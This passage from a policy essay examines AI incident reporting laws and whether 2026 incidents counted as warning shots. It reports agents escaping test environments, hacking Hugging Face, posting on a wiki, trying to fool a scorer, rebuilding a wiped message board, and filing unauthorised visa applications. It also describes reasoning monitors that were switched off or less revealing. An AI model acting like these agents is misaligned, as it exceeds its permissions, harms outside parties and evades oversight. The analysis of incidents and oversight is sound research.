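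The third condition would still be in dispute, because people disagree after a possible warning shot about whether strange behaviour in a test points to a future catastrophe. Under these laws, the developer has to decide this before anyone else sees the facts, and staff who regard the behaviour as a quirk of the test will file nothing. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the information in a report to tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk.

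The wiki episode is a weaker candidate, because the definition covers only deception aimed at the developer. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this episode either. California lets members of the public file reports, so the moderator could have used Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, but thought the posts were spam. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

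A duty to report near misses might have made more difference. If the internal break-in that OpenAI discovered on 5 July had counted as a near miss and the deadline had been 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Under a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Even with the 72-hour deadline, an agency would have had to understand the report and act within days, which is a lot to expect when OpenAI's own staff had missed the break-in's significance.

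### The filings in Brussels

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The European Commission has confirmed that it also received a report on the wiki, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not give the filing date, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard for an episode that began in May.

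It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling when it reported the wiki episode. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting breaches and serious harm, but TNW found no obvious deadline for unintended behaviour that does no measurable damage. OpenAI may have reported the episode out of caution. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

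Article 55 may also miss incidents caused by unreleased models, because its duties apply only once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI had not done this with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, though the duties may still have applied through GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. A future break-in by an unreleased model alone might fall outside the rule. That would be a serious gap, because Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones, and often to run with fewer safeguards. California's law covers internal use, but it applies to very few kinds of event.

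### Why companies hold back

McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, points to liability and legal discovery as obstacles to reporting. In discovery, one side of a lawsuit can demand the other's internal documents, so a company that writes a frank account of why its agents misbehaved may be creating evidence against itself. Saying nothing or reporting vaguely is legally safer. This is a particular problem for attribution because the explanation of the cause is also the part of a report most likely to establish fault.

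Companies are more willing to share information with each other. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice.

One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that limits what a company risks by reporting honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests this protection and a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. A safe harbour might make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to hold the company responsible. GovAI recommends only piloting safe harbours.

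GovAI's other proposals would address most of the failures of 2026. They would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the doubt about unreleased models. GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which the volunteers searching for stray agents lacked, and rules specifying which data developers must preserve. Those rules would help in a case like Hugging Face only if developers kept the logs where agents could not reach them, because otherwise they would be preserving a falsified record.

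GovAI's proposal for independent investigations matters most for establishing motive. METR and Redwood Research could correct OpenAI's account only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reported that, at OpenAI's request, the two groups agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. The EU rules do not require an outside investigation. GovAI would require one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan fixes, have them checked, and share the lessons.

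Arnold and Llerena would change what triggers a report. They think a company should report whatever is most likely to change the understanding of risk: something unexpected, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. Both 2026 events would easily qualify. "Unexpected" is vague, and the carmakers showed that companies can exploit vague terms, so Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the definition as it learned. To limit the burden, they would accept a bare notice at first and a full account once the company had dealt with the problem.

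After the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to develop new safety rules. On 18 November his administration published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not define which further events companies would have to report.

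On 5 September, OpenAI promised a disclosure framework for misalignment within weeks. TNW observed that the framework's value would depend on whether it set a threshold for incidents that cause no damage, like the one on the wiki.

### Who gets to read the reports

Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be candid and can keep details of security flaws from attackers. But it also means that officials may learn the right explanation of an event from a report while everyone else still believes the wrong one. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share the reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies, but don't have to. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the shared versions may omit whatever a company calls a trade secret.

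Arnold and Llerena accept the need for some secrecy but warn against too much. After the Hugging Face disclosure, many of the best questions came from people outside government, including staff at OpenAI and its competitors, who discussed the published facts in posts and blogs. Under a purely confidential system, they would not have had those facts to discuss.

California's emergency office must produce its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents for the governor and the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law requires the office to anonymise and combine the information, so readers probably won't learn which company's system did what. The summary covers only critical safety incidents, so it need not include the Hugging Face break-in.

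## Would systematic reporting let society recognise a warning shot?

Reporting can help establish what happened and whose system did it, and in 2026 detailed disclosures repeatedly led people to find further incidents. It is less useful for settling what an event means. After the Hugging Face break-in, people who broadly agreed on the facts still disagreed about whether it was a sign of AI slipping out of control or a badly secured test. The public did not learn of either of the year's two events through a database or a compulsory report.

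### The case for a shared record

AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do. Arnold and Llerena argue that evidence from real incidents narrows this gap and can resolve political as well as factual disagreements. Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, but a collection of incidents shows which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. It can also show which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm, so a good record would sometimes reassure people.

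People also need shared terms. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a category for events in which an agent compromises its operator's controls without being instructed to. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if manipulation by an outsider was the main cause. Hugging Face's staff had no such category in July, when they wrote about an "attacker".

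The best evidence for disclosure is that it led others to look for similar cases. After OpenAI came forward in July, its rival Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own test runs, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from early August, recounts that Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had got out and hacked outside organisations. The search that turned up DseWiki also followed from the break-in. When the researchers published their wiki findings, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave their data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours, Axios reported.

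Earlier disclosure might have prevented harm. Visitors from OpenAI's network were looking at the wiki on 21 June, almost three weeks before the break-in. Outsiders would have learned from a public account at that point that OpenAI's agents were using other people's websites to cheat on tests, and somebody might have asked what the company's hacking tests involved. This is speculation, and OpenAI's own staff let testing continue despite similar signs.

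OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A disclosure in June would have helped if it had led the company to switch the software on.

### Telling a grave sign from a contained fault

In July the public had two short company posts to go on. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Stephen Casper's questions about the break-in, which Arnold and Llerena relayed, are useful because the answers would push a reader towards one interpretation or the other. OpenAI's August post supplies at least partial answers:

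| Casper's question | What OpenAI disclosed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was the test environment to escape? | Agents chained together previously unknown flaws in a server that supplied software packages | Strong hacking ability, beyond what a careless setup would explain |
| What pressures were the agents under? | 93% of the tasks they discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Partly a fault in the test |
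| How did the safeguards differ from those on public models? | In a later test, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 | Less immediate danger from public products |
| How hard was it to stop the agents? | Staff rebuilt the server and in doing so wiped the message board, but by 8 July the agents had made another | Closing individual holes was not enough |

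The middle two answers make the break-in look like a fault that OpenAI can fix. The other two are more worrying, and so is OpenAI's finding, from its training records, that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. The impossible tasks didn't create this habit, though they may have brought it out.

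The agents' recorded reasoning makes the incident even harder to interpret. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still to get the solution. Others read the message board, decided that the activity was unethical and left. The agents' efforts to fool the scorer were pointless, because OpenAI's version never checked how they had found an answer.

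Someone with these facts can form a far more precise opinion than anyone outside OpenAI could in July, but most of the facts come from OpenAI. The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. That is reassuring, but it also means that OpenAI had the power to redact their report. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard to press.

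### Same facts, different conclusions

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that facts can settle whether an event was a warning shot, because that is a conclusion people draw and not something they observe. By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so some people can see a warning where others see a minor bug that is soon patched. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because it plainly couldn't carry them out. On this view, people who promise to take a danger seriously after a warning shot haven't committed to accepting any particular evidence, because they will decide for themselves what counts as one.

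Reactions to the Hugging Face incident were divided. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and the researcher Theo Bearman told Common Dreams that it was a "quintessential" one. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, was unimpressed. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. The security expert Marcus Hutchins thought OpenAI's July announcement was more publicity than apology, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that specialists at the Black Hat security conference in August said agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, but were surprised that AI companies had lacked the controls to see it happening.

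Still, some conclusions have better support than others, and later incidents can test them. Mitchell's remark fits the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had asked for hacking. It doesn't explain DseWiki, where the agents had been assigned web research, or a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Mitchell's broader point, that AI systems have long found shortcuts their designers didn't intend, could explain all three incidents. A record of several incidents can therefore rule out "it was told to hack" as a general explanation, though people may still disagree about how dangerous the shortcuts are.

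The dispute over containment might narrow in the same way. The security specialists have a point, since OpenAI's own figures show how much ordinary safeguards would have helped. But researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both could be true, and further reports would help show which matters more. If companies tighten their controls and break-outs continue at the same rate, the containment explanation will look weaker.

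Another possible answer to Gwern is to agree in advance on what would count as a warning. Elmore's Anthropic example shows the limits of this approach, because experts had agreed on a criterion and then argued about whether the behaviour met it.

### Causes that a report might miss

Another problem is that AI developers train their systems without understanding how they work inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, compare this with the Apollo 1 fire in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the fire killed the crew in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire near a leaking coolant line. They fixed the design, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon did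 so. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, the company retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. A developer filling in an incident report may therefore be unable to give a root cause.

They wrote this in August 2025, and OpenAI's account a year later is more detailed than they might have expected. In it, OpenAI traces the behaviour to particular patterns in training, and says it believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training agents to work in teams. This is closer to identifying which part of training produced the fault than to identifying the fault itself.

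What little OpenAI could report about motive in August depended on reading the agents' written reasoning, which may become harder. Nolan reported that OpenAI found the reasoning of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A company could then comply fully with a reporting rule and still have less to report about motive than OpenAI did.

Some harms might not reveal that AI was involved. If somebody used a chatbot to help design a virus, the virus itself might carry no sign of this. The chatbot's developer could search its logs, but only if it had kept them and was willing to look. The culprit could also have spread the work across several accounts or used a freely downloadable model, which leaves no central record. Scientists still dispute how COVID-19 began, and investigators of a future outbreak would also have to establish whether AI played a part.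 Reports of near misses could help a little. If a developer caught users seeking help to design a virus and reported the attempts, officials would know about the danger without having to reconstruct it after an outbreak.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use COVID-19 to argue that shocks don't reliably produce sensible responses. A laboratory leak was at least possible, yet governments did little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. They advise preparing now, because a warning helps only people who are ready to respond to it. This is close to Elmore's view. It is also compatible with reporting, since a system for collecting and investigating incidents is one of the preparations a government could make.

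### False alarms and fatigue

More reporting would also give people more material to misread. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States accepts reports from anyone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers had to report deaths after vaccination whether or not they suspected the vaccine was the cause. Opponents of vaccination then presented the raw totals as deaths caused by vaccines, although some of the millions of people vaccinated were bound to die of something else soon afterwards.

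The same system proved useful in April 2021, when officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot. Medical investigators had examined those cases and knew roughly how rare the condition normally was. AI incident reporting doesn't have either advantage yet. Nobody knows how many tasks agents carry out for each one that goes wrong, and the OECD's monitor recorded one break-in as about a dozen entries. An agency that published AI reports would need to keep allegations separate from findings, and would need staff to investigate the allegations.

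Fatigue may be the harder problem. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the wiki by worrying that "maybe agent escapes are the new normal". But events that seem normal stop being news, and Yudkowsky and Soares, like Elmore, expect people to shrug at each slightly more competent escape. Hoefer's growing collection of incidents could therefore persuade specialists that a pattern exists while leading everyone else to ignore it. Regular reports would probably need to emphasise what had changed, such as a new ability or a safeguard that no longer worked.

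### How people responded in 2026

Several events had a fair claim to be warnings before July, and most were already public. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists them:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
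- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had got out of a test environment and, without instruction, posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.

Anthropic disclosed the Mythos case and hardly anyone reacted, which suggests that disclosure is not enough. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face case got attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. That is plausible but hard to test, since the events differ in other ways too. Humans directed the Chinese and Mexican attacks, so those were mainly warnings about crime. The Mythos case had no prominent victim. The Hugging Face case had a victim and no human culprit, and it was easy to follow.

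Even then, the response came in stages. In late July Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the implications. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. According to Platformer, interest surged again after METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page report on 26 August. The basic facts had been public for five weeks, but the report added detail about what the agents had done and why, of a kind that the state laws don't require.

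The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the groups of agents on the message board "civilizations", and critics replied that such language distracted from OpenAI's responsibility for its own systems. A commentary in Fortune (2026) said the criticism had merit and called for a regulator that could force companies to hand over evidence.

In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He sent 16 questions and said it was reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked the inquiries to growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control.

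Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, at which he said Altman had declined to appear. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes Hawley's proposed principle: "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before the hearing, a campaign group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, in a case the company calls meritless. Liability for damage is a sensible response to a negligent company, but it treats the break-in much like any other industrial accident. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead, a question they would have to answer in response to a warning about much larger dangers.

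Some people who want AI development stopped find this encouraging. They argue that no disaster is needed, because the public's main problem is inattention, which smaller events like the Hugging Face incident can fix. Politicians would also be protecting their own lives, so they might treat AI as they would a possible war. The precedent they cite is nuclear weapons, whose danger governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. But recognising the danger led governments to build the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to give them up. Events in 2026 do support the more modest claim that a smaller incident can get politicians' attention, since Congress investigated the Hugging Face incident even though nobody died.

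### Who brought the events to light

Hugging Face, the victim, made the break-in public. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, a blog post, argues that OpenAI then probably felt forced to disclose its part. That may be right, though OpenAI came forward a day after the two companies matched their findings. An automatic alert inside OpenAI had led to the match, so The Next Web goes too far when it says automated detection has found none of these break-outs.

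The wiki came to light because outsiders went looking. They told Seetharaman and Satter that they recognised the posts as the work of AI agents from the posts' speed and focus on the sort of technical questions companies use in tests. The wiki's moderator had no reason to know what such tests look like. Most victims will be more like the moderator than like Hugging Face, which had specialists who could reconstruct the whole attack. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, Hoefer reports. Only Anthropic was well placed to explain where the tip had come from. The police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report the incident.

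No US law clearly required a report of either OpenAI event, so the two cases mostly show how recognition happens without a strong reporting regime. They don't show that databases and compulsory reports fail. Both cases also involve the same company in the same summer, and both are events that somebody eventually recognised, since nobody can count those that everyone missed.

OpenAI's conduct allows one rough comparison between voluntary and mandatory reporting. After the Hugging Face break-in, two Democratic congressmen, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The European Commission, which can legally require reports, received one about the wiki but won't say when. If OpenAI filed it before Reuters published the story on 4 September, Commission officials knew about the wiki while members of Congress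 were still waiting for an answer.
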